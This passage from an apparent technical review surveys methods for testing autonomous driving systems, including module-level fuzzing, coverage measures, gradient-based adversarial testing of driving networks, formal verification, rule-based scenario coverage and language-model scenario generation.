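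| Module | Smallest errors | Failures | Largest errors | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | up to 10% of box size | 3% | up to 50% | 19% |
| Prediction | up to 0.1 m | 1% | up to 1 m | 45% |
| Planning | up to 0.1 m | 3% | up to 0.5 m | 31% |

Errors of intermediate size caused failures in at most 17% of runs. Most module errors are harmless because the rest of the system tolerates them or because they concern something irrelevant, such as a distant car that never comes near the ego vehicle's path. A list of module errors therefore shows little about which ones are dangerous.

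MoDitector searches for scenarios in which the run ends in a collision, the chosen module makes an error shortly before it, and no other module does. This requires a separate oracle for each module.

| Module | What the oracle compares |
|---|---|
| Perception | Detected boxes with the true boxes from the simulator |
| Prediction | Predicted paths with the paths that the objects went on to take |
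| Planning | The ego vehicle's planned path with the predicted paths of other objects |
| Control | The planned position and speed at the next step with the actual ones |

A module can make a bad decision because it received bad input, and the oracles are designed to account for this. If perception places a car 1 m too far to the left, the prediction oracle shifts the car's true path 1 m to the left and compares the prediction with the shifted path. The planning oracle counts an error only if the planned path runs into an object at its predicted position, so a planner passes even if it hits a car it had no information about.

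For perception, the error at each moment is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{D - d_n}{D} \cdot \text{IoU}_n$$

where *N* is the number of detected objects, *D* is the range of the sensors and *d* is an object's distance. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the detected box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Nearby objects have more weight. The sum includes only objects that perception has detected, so a car that it has missed altogether does not raise the error.

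MoDitector counts an error only if it exceeds a tolerance (0.5 for perception) and occurs in the last 0.5 s before the collision. In the cut-in example, with a gap of 15 m and a late perception report, the cars collide about 1.6 s after the cut-in. By then the perception module has been reporting the other car correctly for 0.9 s, so the oracle finds no perception error in the 0.5 s window and misses the delay that caused the crash.

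The tool then searches by fuzzing, changing earlier scenarios and keeping the promising ones. Its score for a scenario is

$$\phi = \sum_{\text{last } 0.5\ \text{s}} \left( \delta_{target} - \bar{\delta}_{others} \right) - d_{min}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}_{others}$ is the average error of the other three modules and $d_{min}$ is the smallest distance to any object during the run. The score rises if the chosen module does worse, the others do better, or the vehicle comes closer to a collision. Scenarios with high scores, known as seeds, are more likely to be the starting point for the next test. MoDitector usually makes small changes to the best seeds, adjusting the weather and the speeds of other vehicles. It makes large changes to the worst seeds, including new routes for those vehicles.

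Each search lasted three hours, and Wang and colleagues averaged the results of three repetitions. One scenario took 176 s to process, 98% of it in the simulator, so a search covered only about 60 scenarios. MoDitector found 216.7 single-module failures in total, against 79.0 for the best existing tool, BehAVExplor. (BehAVExplor's results for the individual scenarios add up to about 85, which makes little difference.) But MoDitector searches for one module at a time, so its total combines four sets of searches. A comparison module by module is fairer:

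| Module | MoDitector | Best other tool | Repaired on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 89% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 100% |

On this measure, MoDitector found two to three times as many failures. Much of the gain came from including module errors in the score. When Wang and colleagues removed them and used only distance, the number of prediction failures found fell from 75.3 to 33.0.

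To check the diagnoses, Wang and colleagues reran each failure with the suspect module's output replaced by a correct one. The last column of the table shows the percentage of collisions that disappeared. For perception and prediction, the replacement was the true state of the simulated world, so the 89% is good evidence that the tool had found the right module. For planning and control, the replacement was immediate braking, which would prevent many collisions whatever their cause, so the 100% is much weaker evidence.

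The method needs the true position of every object, so it works only in a simulator or on hand-labeled recordings. It also discards failures that involve several modules, which made up about two-thirds of the failures in the first experiment. DriveFuzz found a serious failure of this kind in Autoware, where perception measures the distance to an obstacle from the center of the ego vehicle and the planner also ignores the vehicle's size. This has no visible effect on a straight road, but in a turn the edge of the bumper hits a stationary car that the system has detected correctly. Wang and colleagues plan to extend their tool to combinations of modules.

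### Why code coverage is a poor guide

Gray-box fuzzers for ordinary software build on inputs that run new code, because bugs are often in code that no test has reached. This works less well for driving systems. For example, a simple planner for the cut-in computes the smallest safe gap and brakes hard if the actual gap is smaller. Two runs, one at 12 m and one at 30 m, execute every line and both branches. Coverage is then complete, so it no longer guides the fuzzer toward trying 13 m, 14 m or a faster car, even though the outcome depends on the exact gap and speed.

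Kim and colleagues recorded which code ran while their tool, DriveFuzz, tested Autoware, a full driving system, for six hours. Code coverage soon levelled off at about 32%, but the vehicle kept behaving in new ways in new parts of the map, including colliding and speeding. The code that never ran included the graphical interface, visualization, and modules that this setup did not use, such as alternative controllers. They explain that the behavior of such a system depends mainly on the data that its parts exchange, and much less on which branches of the code run.

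The experiment shows that coverage would soon have stopped helping a coverage-guided search choose tests. It also shows that 32% is a poor measure of how thoroughly the driving was tested, since no traffic scenario would run the code for an unused controller. It does not show how many failures a coverage-guided search would have found, because DriveFuzz did not use coverage to choose its tests.

### Methods that read the planner's code

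The values inside the planner's conditions provide a more detailed signal. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, used these values in PlanFuzz, a tool that looks for overly cautious planners. A car that stops for no good reason can block a road or cause a rear-end collision, and an attacker could use ordinary objects to make it stop.

One of the flaws they found was in Apollo 5.0. Before driving along a lane, the planner checks whether the lane is wide enough. It subtracts a safety buffer of 0.4 m beside each obstacle and compares the remaining width with that of the vehicle, 2.11 m including mirrors. Suppose the lane is 2.7 m wide and a cardboard box stands just outside its left edge. That leaves 2.3 m, which is enough. A second box then moves toward the right edge from outside:

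| Distance of second box from lane edge (m) | Remaining width (m) | Margin over 2.11 m | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.19 | Drive |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.09 | Drive |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | −0.01 | Stop |
| 0 | 1.9 | −0.21 | Stop |

When the second box is 0.2 m outside the lane, the vehicle stops permanently even though the lane is empty. A tester who sees only the planner's decision gets "drive" at both 0.4 m and 0.3 m, and cannot tell that 0.3 m is closer to a failure. PlanFuzz reads the margin from the running code and moves the box to reduce the margin. This applies the idea behind the robustness score in black-box testing to a variable inside the planner.

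The tool recognizes failures using *planning invariants*, rules about what should not change the vehicle's decision. For example, stationary objects outside the lane should not stop a vehicle that is following the lane. Someone also has to mark where in the source code the planner abandons its intended maneuver, which took one of the researchers less than an hour.

PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in Apollo and Autoware, eight of which could keep the vehicle from reaching its destination. It took 46 s on average to find each one, against 208 s when the researchers replaced the guided search with random sampling. A standard fuzzer found none of the nine in 24 hours, although it lacked both the guidance and PlanFuzz's rules for placing objects. PlanFuzz is this fast because it runs only the planner on recorded inputs, so Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws with the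 complete system in a simulator. In one, Autoware stopped about 10 m before two boxes beside a clear lane and was still stopped half an hour later.

The versions they tested are old, but researchers still test Apollo's planner. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested version 7.0 in *SafePlanner*. Apollo's planner sorts traffic situations into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane, turning at traffic lights or making an emergency stop. The researchers extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the source code, including staying in the same one. They combined the 30 transitions they could test with their maps and settings with 32 ways another vehicle might move, such as cutting in from the left while slowing down, to get 712 starting scenarios. Fuzzing expanded these to 20,635 tests.

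SafePlanner thus uses the code to choose where to start, but not to decide where to search next. The search score uses only the distance to the other vehicle and the ego vehicle's lane position and heading angle, all of which are visible from outside. SafePlanner recorded 520 cases in which the vehicle collided, got stuck or failed its mission. After the tests, the researchers used the planner's error messages, stop reasons and other internal data to group these into 156 cases, which they then grouped by hand into 15 causes.

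One of the causes was a lane-change threshold that was 8 cm too low. Apollo plans a lane change only if the centers of the two lanes are close enough together. The limit is half of each lane's width plus a buffer of 0.3 m, which gives 3.8 m for two lanes 3.5 m wide. On one road the measured distance was 3.88 m, so the planner dropped the lane change without notifying the driver, and the vehicle never reached its destination. A black-box test would show the car stuck before an intersection but would not reveal the cause. The researchers patched this fault and three others. The failures disappeared, and further tests showed no side effects.

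In a nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found about ten distinct bugs and random testing found four. Removing either the code-based starting scenarios or the guided search reduced the number of bugs found by about three, so the two contributed roughly equally.

SafePlanner's tests ran 83.6% of the functions in the chosen planning components and covered 63.2% of the decisions. These figures cannot be compared with DriveFuzz's 32% of Autoware, because Kim and colleagues left out unreachable code, code that needs a different configuration, and situations they did not intend to test. Coverage was more useful to SafePlanner for finding gaps than for guiding the search. For example, it showed that the vehicle never entered the "creep" stage of a right turn, in which it should edge slowly into the intersection, because with the configured settings its speed was always above the threshold for skipping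 that stage.

The four tools use internal information at different points:

| Tool | To find failures | To explain them |
|---|---|---|
| DriveFuzz | None | Recorded data, by hand |
| MoDitector | Module outputs | The same module outputs, automatically |
| PlanFuzz | Values in the planner's conditions | The condition that changed |
| SafePlanner | Scene transitions from the source code | Internal messages, then by hand |

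The terms "gray-box" and "white-box" do not describe these differences well. Wan and colleagues, for example, assume white-box access to the planner but adapted their guidance from a gray-box fuzzing technique. Before letting an outside tester use one of these tools, a developer needs to know whether it requires source code. PlanFuzz and SafePlanner do, while MoDitector needs only the module outputs.

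### Neuron coverage

The conditions in Apollo's planner are readable because programmers wrote them. A neural network has no such conditions, only layers of simple units, called neurons, whose numerical weights come from training. *DeepXplore*, an early tool for white-box testing of neural networks, introduced a substitute for code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input in the test set *T*:

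$$NC(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, n : \text{output}(n, x) > t \ \text{for some } x \in T \,\}\right|}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons. If a sunny street activates 400 of them and a street at night activates 200 others, the two images together give 60% coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes the measure as the counterpart of statement coverage, which counts the program statements that have run.

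The argument for neuron coverage was that ordinary code coverage is almost useless here, because much the same code runs for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that neuron coverage varied much more between inputs. Even a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that a large part of each network was untested. Researchers soon proposed finer versions, such as dividing each neuron's output range into sections and counting the sections reached. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists variants from every stage of the field between 2017 and 2025, including some for networks that control a machine over time.

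But a high value is useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults, and most of the evidence is against this:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found little relation between the coverage of a network's test set and its resistance to small input changes. Where a relation appeared, it was weak and sometimes ran the wrong way.
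- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and compared their coverage with the share of adversarial images, which contain small changes meant to fool the network. For one advanced measure the correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them.
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator.

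Much of this work used image classifiers, and a driving network might behave differently. The nearest evidence comes from Mountain Car, a simple game in which a network learns to drive a car up a hill. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) reports that an earlier study found no link between high neuron coverage and good performance in this game.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, report a result more favorable to coverage-driven testing. They confirmed that it finds fewer defects than gradient-based methods, but retraining a network on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. The two methods therefore seem to find different kinds of defect, and a developer who drops coverage-driven testing may miss some.

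Newer measures also have problems. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that Neural Coverage, a leading example, can fall when tests are added and can change with the order of the tests, which violates two basic requirements of a coverage measure. A team that used such a measure as a release criterion could get a different result by running the same tests in a different order.

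### Following the gradient

For a network that steers from camera images, the gradient gives the change in steering angle for a small change in each pixel. If *g* is the gradient and no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in steering is roughly

$$\Delta_{steering} \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Suppose an image has 100,000 pixel values, and changing any one of them by 1 unit shifts the steering by only 0.0001°. Changing every value by 2 units in the worst direction would shift the steering by 20°, although a person would hardly notice the difference in the image. A random change of the same size would have almost no effect, because the increases and decreases would largely cancel out. White-box access helps so much here because it lets testers calculate the worst direction for each value.

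*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) applied this principle to three end-to-end models. Earlier methods mostly attacked steering alone, and many computed a new change for every image. UniAda computes a single pattern for a whole video clip, aiming to make the model steer to the right and accelerate. It repeatedly runs all the clip's images through the model, calculates the gradient of a combined target, and adjusts the pattern. It also keeps rebalancing the weights of the two aims, because one can dominate the other.

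The tests used 14 short clips, seven from CARLA and seven from real roads. No pixel value could change by more than 2 in the simulated clips or 5 in the real ones. The average errors in the intended direction were:

| Model | Clips | Steering error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | Simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | Real | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

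DeepManeuver, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the state of the art, reached 22.6°, 17.0° and 0.6° for steering and does not target speed. The effect on MotionTransformer was much smaller, possibly because that model also uses optical flow, a record of how things move between frames, and UniAda changed only the camera images.

These errors are large, but they do not show that a car would crash, because the clips are recordings. In closed-loop simulation, drifting right would change the camera's view of the road, and the model might correct the drift or the pattern might stop working. It is also unclear how the pattern would get into the images on a real road. In their 2026 review, Song and colleagues presented UniAda to practitioners at a car manufacturer, who questioned whether such pixel changes resemble anything a camera would capture.

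The same practitioners were more interested in *Driving into Danger*, a 2023 method that puts an adversarial pattern on a simulated pedestrian's clothing. They had seen similar problems in practice, where systems partly or entirely missed pedestrians because their clothes blended into the background. UniAda's results are better read as a measure of a model's sensitivity than as a list of situations to expect on the road.

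Attackers do not always need access to a network's weights. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Veith, Fischer et al., 2019) describes two alternatives. Attackers can train a substitute network on the target's outputs and compute the gradients on the substitute, since images that fool one network often fool another. They can also estimate the gradients from the target's outputs alone. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes such attacks harder but does not prevent them.

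### Formal verification

A gradient search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given set. For a steering network, the set might be every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most 2 units per pixel, and the property might be that the steering angle changes by less than 1°.

No one can check these images one by one, so a verifier analyzes the whole set at once. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*u* − *v*), where *u* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *v* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this step layer by layer up to the steering angle. If the final range is narrow enough, the property holds for every image in the set.

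The ranges come out too wide. If a later neuron computes *u* − *u*, the answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges gets anything from −0.2 to 0.2, because it doesn't record that both values are the same. Such errors accumulate over the layers, and in a large network the final range may be so wide that the verifier can't prove anything, even if the network is safe. More precise methods track how values depend on each other, but they require much more computation. Veith and colleagues describe one of them, AI², which gives reliable proofs but handles only certain types of layer.

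Faster verifiers would ease this problem, but it would still be hard to state what to prove. "All images within 2 units of this photograph" is a precise set, but it contains no new pedestrians and no other angle of view. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Driving also depends on the vehicle, the road and the other drivers, so a proof about one network's output is not enough to prove how the car will drive.

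One response is to combine exact analysis with testing. Veith and colleagues describe a gray-box method by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia that first works out which situations the rest of the system handles safely if perception is perfect. It then searches only those situations for perception errors that cause a failure. In the cut-in, gaps below 13.3 m end in a collision even with perfect perception, so the method searches only larger gaps, where any collision is due to perception. This narrows the search considerably, but the search still cannot prove that no errors remain.

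### What is left inside an end-to-end model

Most of the gray-box methods above require a modular driving system. Wang and colleagues limited MoDitector to such systems, and PlanFuzz depends on hand-written planning rules. If an end-to-end model brakes late in the cut-in, the time stamps on the camera images and the brake command show only the total delay.

All 16 methods for testing end-to-end systems that Song and colleagues reviewed generate critical scenarios. They describe only one, UniAda, as white-box, and date it to 2024. Yet the practitioners in their study rated the question of how to adapt conventional methods such as unit testing, which checks each part of a program separately, at 4.0 out of 5 for importance and urgency.

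A tester may still have partial access to an end-to-end model, depending on how it is built. If the model outputs a path and leaves the steering to a separate controller, a tester can compare the planned movement with the actual one, as MoDitector does for its control module. Some models also have extra outputs. CILRS, for instance, produces an estimate of the vehicle's speed from the camera image along with the control commands. A tester could compare that estimate with the true speed in the simulator as a small test of perception.

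Anyone with the weights can also inspect the activity of the neurons. But MoDitector can compare a detected box with a true box, whereas no one knows the correct output of a particular neuron. Activity can therefore show that a situation is unusual for the model, but not that the model has interpreted it incorrectly.

A tester can also change one input and keep the others fixed. Song and colleagues describe CADiffusion, a 2025 method that uses an image generator to alter the lane markings in a road image while preserving the shape of the road. Practitioners thought such camera-only changes could help them separate the effects of different sensors in a system that combines several. If a model stops braking for a pedestrian when only the camera image changes, the tester learns that the model relied on the camera, but not why it failed.

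## Knowledge-based testing

Knowledge-based testing starts from what people already know about driving, so it needs no access to the software and very little recorded traffic. Most of the work is translating laws and lists of hazards into numbers a simulator can use.

### Where the scenarios come from

Each of the main sources leads to a different version of the cut-in:

| Source | What the tester takes from it | Resulting cut-in test |
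|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | A duty and the situation in which it applies | The ego vehicle must restore a safe following distance |
| Standards and regulations | Required results, often with numbers | No collision at gaps above 11.8 m (Regulation 157, which is legally binding) |
| Hazard analysis | Ways in which a function could go wrong | The other car emerges from behind a truck, so perception may report it late |
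| Crash typologies | Common sequences of events before a crash | The other car cuts in, then brakes hard |
| ODD limits | The edge of the permitted conditions | The cut-in happens in the heaviest rain that the ODD allows |
| Vehicle physics | What the brakes can achieve | The gap is just above 13.3 m |

Hazard analysis depends most on judgment. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, engineers take one function at a time and combine it with guide words such as "no", "late" and "too much". For the function "brake for a car that cuts in", they use "late" to ask what could delay the braking, and "too much" to ask what happens to a truck close behind if the car brakes too hard. Each plausible answer becomes a functional scenario. In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), engineers start from commands and ask when giving or withholding each one would be dangerous. *Testing Autonomous Driving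 Systems* (Li, Sifakis et al., 2025) places this kind of analysis within the scope of two safety standards, UL 4600 and SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality, ISO 21448).

Crash typologies describe events to test but give few of the numbers a test needs. The US road safety agency NHTSA has defined 37 types of pre-crash situation, and the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark for driving models, uses ten of them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, extracted the details from the Leaderboard's code. In one type, a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of the ego vehicle. The distance is 12 m plus 1.5 m for each lane between the vehicle and the roadside, and the pedestrian's speed is 3 m/s plus 0.4 m/s for each lane of the road. With one lane to the side and two in total, the pedestrian is 13.5 m ahead and moves at 3.8 m/s,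 a running pace. A programmer chose these values, because the crash type specifies only that a pedestrian crosses.

An ODD limit needs two tests with different oracles, one on each side of the limit. If the ODD ends at 10 mm of rain an hour, the system should drive safely at 9 mm and should refuse to drive, or hand over control, at 11 mm.

### From a traffic rule to a verdict

Virginia law requires drivers who overtake a cyclist to leave at least three feet (0.9 m) to the side. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, test driving models against rules from Virginia's traffic code, and they write the overtaking rule as a formula:

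$$(\textit{behind} \land \textit{safe} \land \mathbf{F}\,\textit{in front}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(\textit{safe}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{in front})$$

The precondition, before the arrow, is that the ego vehicle starts behind the bicycle at a safe distance and is in front of it at some later step (**F**). If this holds, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the next step (**X**) until (**U**) it is in front. In this example, a safe distance is at least the legal 0.9 m.

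The logical scenario gives each parameter a range. Saha and colleagues translate "near" as more than 10 m and at most 16 m, which can serve here as the range for the starting distance. The bicycle's speed might range from 3 to 6 m/s. The ego vehicle's speed is not a parameter because the tester controls the vehicle's route but not its speed. One concrete scenario has a starting distance of 12 m and a bicycle speed of 4 m/s.

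Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 8 m/s and passes with 0.7 m to the side. With a car 4.5 m long and a bicycle 1.7 m long, the log would read:

| Time (s) | Position of ego vehicle | Distance to bicycle (m) | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Behind | 12.0 | Yes |
| 2 | Behind | 4.1 | Yes |
| 3 | Alongside | 0.7 | No |
| 4 | Alongside | 0.7 | No |
| 5 | In front | 1.9 | Yes |

The oracle first checks the precondition, which holds because the car started behind the bicycle and ended up in front. It then finds an unsafe distance at 3 s, so the system fails the test. If the car had stayed behind the bicycle, the formula would have been true, because an "if" statement holds whenever its condition is false. The tester would have recorded a pass without testing the rule.

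A formula can also miss part of a rule's purpose. This one stops requiring a safe distance once the car is in front, so a car that then swerved back across the bicycle's path would still satisfy the formula. It also omits the same law's requirement of a "reasonable speed". Saha and colleagues report that their specification language can express 110 of the 114 relevant requirements in the Virginia code, but someone who knows the law still has to check each translation.

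### Ontologies and the layers of a scene

Experts who write scenarios one at a time work slowly and overlook combinations. A program can instead generate scenes from an ontology, which *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023) describes as a formal, machine-readable model of a domain. An ontology contains concepts (vehicle, lane), relations between them (ahead of, drives on), attributes (lane width), individual instances, and axioms, which are constraints such as "a car cannot be both ahead of and behind another". The program combines the concepts and discards any scene that breaks an axiom.

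Many ontologies follow the five-layer model introduced earlier. For the cut-in, the layers might contain:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Road | Straight motorway with two lanes in each direction |
| Traffic infrastructure | Speed limit sign |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks that close the left lane |
| Objects | Ego vehicle and one other car |
| Environment | Dusk, light rain |

Each layer can change while the others stay the same. Removing the roadworks, for example, takes away the other car's reason to cut in. A later version of the model has a sixth layer for digital information, such as radio messages between vehicles.

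Zipfl and colleagues describe a method that generates a start scene and an end scene, then adds the actions that connect them and the parameter ranges. On a two-lane road, another car can be behind, alongside or ahead of the ego vehicle in the next lane, or behind or ahead of it in the same lane. These five positions give 25 pairs of start and end positions. One pair goes from "alongside in the next lane" to "ahead in the same lane", so the program generates the cut-in even if no expert has listed it. Two other cars in different positions give 20 arrangements and 400 pairs, so testers usually cover selected combinations of values instead of all of them.

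Testers can also choose parameter values by dividing each parameter into ranges within which the system should behave the same way, then testing one value from each range or the values at its edges. For the cut-in, the ranges might be gaps that need no braking, gentle braking and full braking. This saves many runs, but testers have to guess where the system's behavior changes.

### The hardest situation a vehicle can manage

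It is easy to write a test that no car could pass. Li and colleagues collected reanalyses of crashes from earlier test methods. Other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 crashes found by AV-Fuzzer and 10 of the 31 found by DriveFuzz. They also caused all 1,109 crashes found by a method that placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed.

A test can also be too easy. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two cars approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at the same time. If their starting distances differ by more than 10 m, the ego vehicle passes even if it doesn't check for the other car.

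Critical-configuration testing (CCTest) avoids both problems by calculating the hardest situation that the vehicle can still manage and testing around it. The cut-in has such a limit at 13.3 m, given a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s²:

| Gap (m) | Best possible result | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Miss by 16.7 m | Little, since a system that takes 2 s to react also passes |
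| 13.5 | Miss by 0.2 m | Whether the system reacts within 0.52 s and brakes fully |
| 13.1 | Impact at 1.7 m/s | Whether the system brakes fully when it cannot avoid the crash |

At a gap of 13.1 m, the oracle should fail the system only if it hits the other car at clearly more than 1.7 m/s, not for any collision. The tests should also use several gaps on each side of the limit, none too close to it, because a simulator that runs at 20 steps a second can delay a reaction by one step, or 0.05 s. That delay uses up half a meter of the gap and turns a pass at 13.5 m into a crash.

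CCTest itself does not include cut-ins. It covers four situations in which the ego vehicle must give way or stop: merging, changing lanes, and crossing an intersection with a yield sign or with traffic lights. At the yield sign, the worst case is a car arriving at the speed limit. If the ego vehicle needs a time *T* to clear the intersection, it may go only if the arriving car's distance *x* satisfies

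$$x \ge v_{limit} \, T$$

A vehicle crossing an intersection must also have room to stop behind any vehicle on the far side. InterFuser, the end-to-end model from the CoCoMagic experiment, needs about 4.8 s from a standstill to clear an intersection 20 m wide. A car arriving at 5 m/s covers 24 m in that time, so InterFuser should wait if the car is closer than that. Li and colleagues ran each test five times. When the arriving car was 5 to 20 m away and the far side was clear, InterFuser entered anyway in nearly every run, so both cars were in the intersection at once. Most of these failures broke a right-of-way rule without causing a collision. InterFuser crossed safely when the arriving car was at least 30 m away.

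*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* compiles results for eight open systems. The percentages give the share of test cases in which the system went when it should have waited. "Stuck" means the system never went, even when it was safe to. The first four systems are modular and the last four are end-to-end.

| System | Merging | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
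| Autoware | 18.0% | Stuck | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| CARLA autopilot | 9.0% | 17.5%, stuck from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | Stuck from 2 of 4 starts |
| LGSVL autopilot | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Always unsafe |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | 9.5% | Stuck | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| TransFuser | 6.8% | Stuck | 71.5% | Stuck |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | Stuck | Nearly always fails | Always fails |

The tests cluster around the hardest cases, so these figures do not measure how often the systems would fail on the road. Yield signs gave nearly every system the most trouble, a weakness that both architectures share. All eight are research or open-source systems, and the end-to-end ones have top speeds of 4 to 6.5 m/s, which Li and colleagues warn can hide faults that appear only at higher speeds.

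More surprisingly, some systems passed a hard test but failed an easier one. All four end-to-end systems did this in at least one situation, in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases, but Apollo was the only modular system that did. For these systems, passing the hardest case does not guarantee passing the rest, though testers often assume it does. Some of these failures may be partly due to chance. Several of InterFuser's occurred in only one of five identical runs, and in one merging test the five runs produced four different verdicts.

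*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, in which the same group introduced CCTest (2024), states that a safe way to drive exists for every failure the method finds. That is a strong basis for blaming the system, but it depends on how the tester measures the vehicle's abilities. For the end-to-end systems, Li and colleagues measured braking distance by letting each system drive toward an obstacle, so a system that reacts slowly gets a longer braking distance and therefore an easier test. If the ego vehicle in the cut-in needed 0.9 s to react, its calculated limit would be 17.3 m, and a crash at 15 m would not count as a failure. A fixed requirement, such as the one in Regulation 157, does not become easier for a slow system.

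Practitioners at the car manufacturer that Song and colleagues studied considered CCTest highly valuable because differences between systems are clearest near the limit of what is safe.

### Covering the ways a rule can apply

While CCTest searches for the hardest version of a situation, STADA, built by Saha and colleagues, searches for every distinct way a rule can come to apply. For example, a Virginia rule on following too closely applies when the ego vehicle is behind a moving vehicle, in the same lane and too close. In the step before the rule starts to apply, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which allows 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, of which four are physically possible. The ego vehicle may have closed in from behind, or it may have already been close and then changed into the lane.

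STADA splits the precondition into such combinations and represents each one as a graph of objects and relations. It then turns each graph into a starting scene in Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes, and plans a route for every vehicle. During the run, it slows down vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds up those behind, because most traffic rules apply only when vehicles are close together.

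The experiment used CARLA, two end-to-end models (InterFuser and TransFuser++), eight rules and a relaxed version of one of them. Together these had 15 feasible combinations. In 80 simulations, STADA reached 12 of the 15 with either model. Random placement reached two or three, and random placement with ten times as many vehicles reached five. STADA exceeded five within about 12 simulations.

The three misses had different causes. One rule required two cars to reach an intersection in exactly the same simulation step, which never happened. When Saha and colleagues relaxed this to "at some later step", STADA succeeded. Another rule covered overtaking in the opposing lane, but neither model overtook that way, even when its route required it. A rule about a maneuver therefore stays untested if the system never attempts it. The third miss was one of the four ways to end up too close behind an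 emergency vehicle.

Saha and colleagues counted the combinations reached but did not report how many violations the tests found. The result shows that STADA tests rules more thoroughly than random placement does, but not whether the extra combinations reveal additional faults.

### Language models as translators

STADA needs an expert to write the formula, whereas language models can start from ordinary text. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn scenario descriptions into Scenic programs. The model first splits the description into the road layout, the ego vehicle, the other objects and the conditions for starting and stopping. It then writes the code one part at a time, using the earlier parts and similar stored examples as context.

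The researchers tested it on 123 descriptions, of which 52 came from UN vehicle regulations, 47 from NHTSA's crash material and 24 from the CARLA Leaderboard. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model, 94 of the programs (76%) ran, compared with 30% and 16% for two earlier tools using the same model. None of the programs ran when the researchers removed the examples and guidance from the prompt, and at most 2% ran with any open-source model they tried.

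A program that runs may still describe the wrong scene. Human evaluation of the running programs, layer by layer, gave these scores:

| Layer | Agreement with the description |
|---|---|
| Weather and time of day | 96% |
| Road | 91% |
| Temporary changes | 83% |
| Traffic lights and signs | 75% |
| Road users and other objects | 58% |

The lowest score is for the layer that matters most in a test. In one description from UN Regulation 171, the car ahead suddenly swerves to avoid a stationary motorcycle. If the generated car brakes instead, the program still runs and the ego vehicle may pass without facing the intended hazard. Gao and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 58%. This is the share of programs that ran multiplied by their average score of 76%, not the share of scenarios that were correct.

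*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) gives the language model less freedom. Its scenarios are data-driven because they come from crash reports, but the pass and fail rules come from the California Vehicle Code. GPT-4o mini reads the written summary and sketch of the crash, then fills in a form with a fixed vocabulary for the environment, road, vehicles and broken rule. A second prompt checks the form against the report. Ordinary software then inserts the values into a template, so the model never writes simulator code.

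Checked against human-written forms for 50 crashes, the forms were correct on the environment and the road in every case, and on the vehicles and the broken rules in 97% to 98%. Ambiguous arrows in police sketches and vague legal wording caused most of the errors. These figures are not comparable with Chat2Scenic's because they measure the form, not the finished simulation. The vocabulary is narrow, listing only cars and trucks as road users.

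Crash reports often omit details, and the software fills them in. If a report gives no speed, the software uses 10 m/s, which the template can vary from 8 to 12 m/s. If the report omits the other vehicle's direction, the software assumes it came from the opposite direction, because that is the most dangerous case. A poorly documented rear-end crash could therefore become a head-on one.

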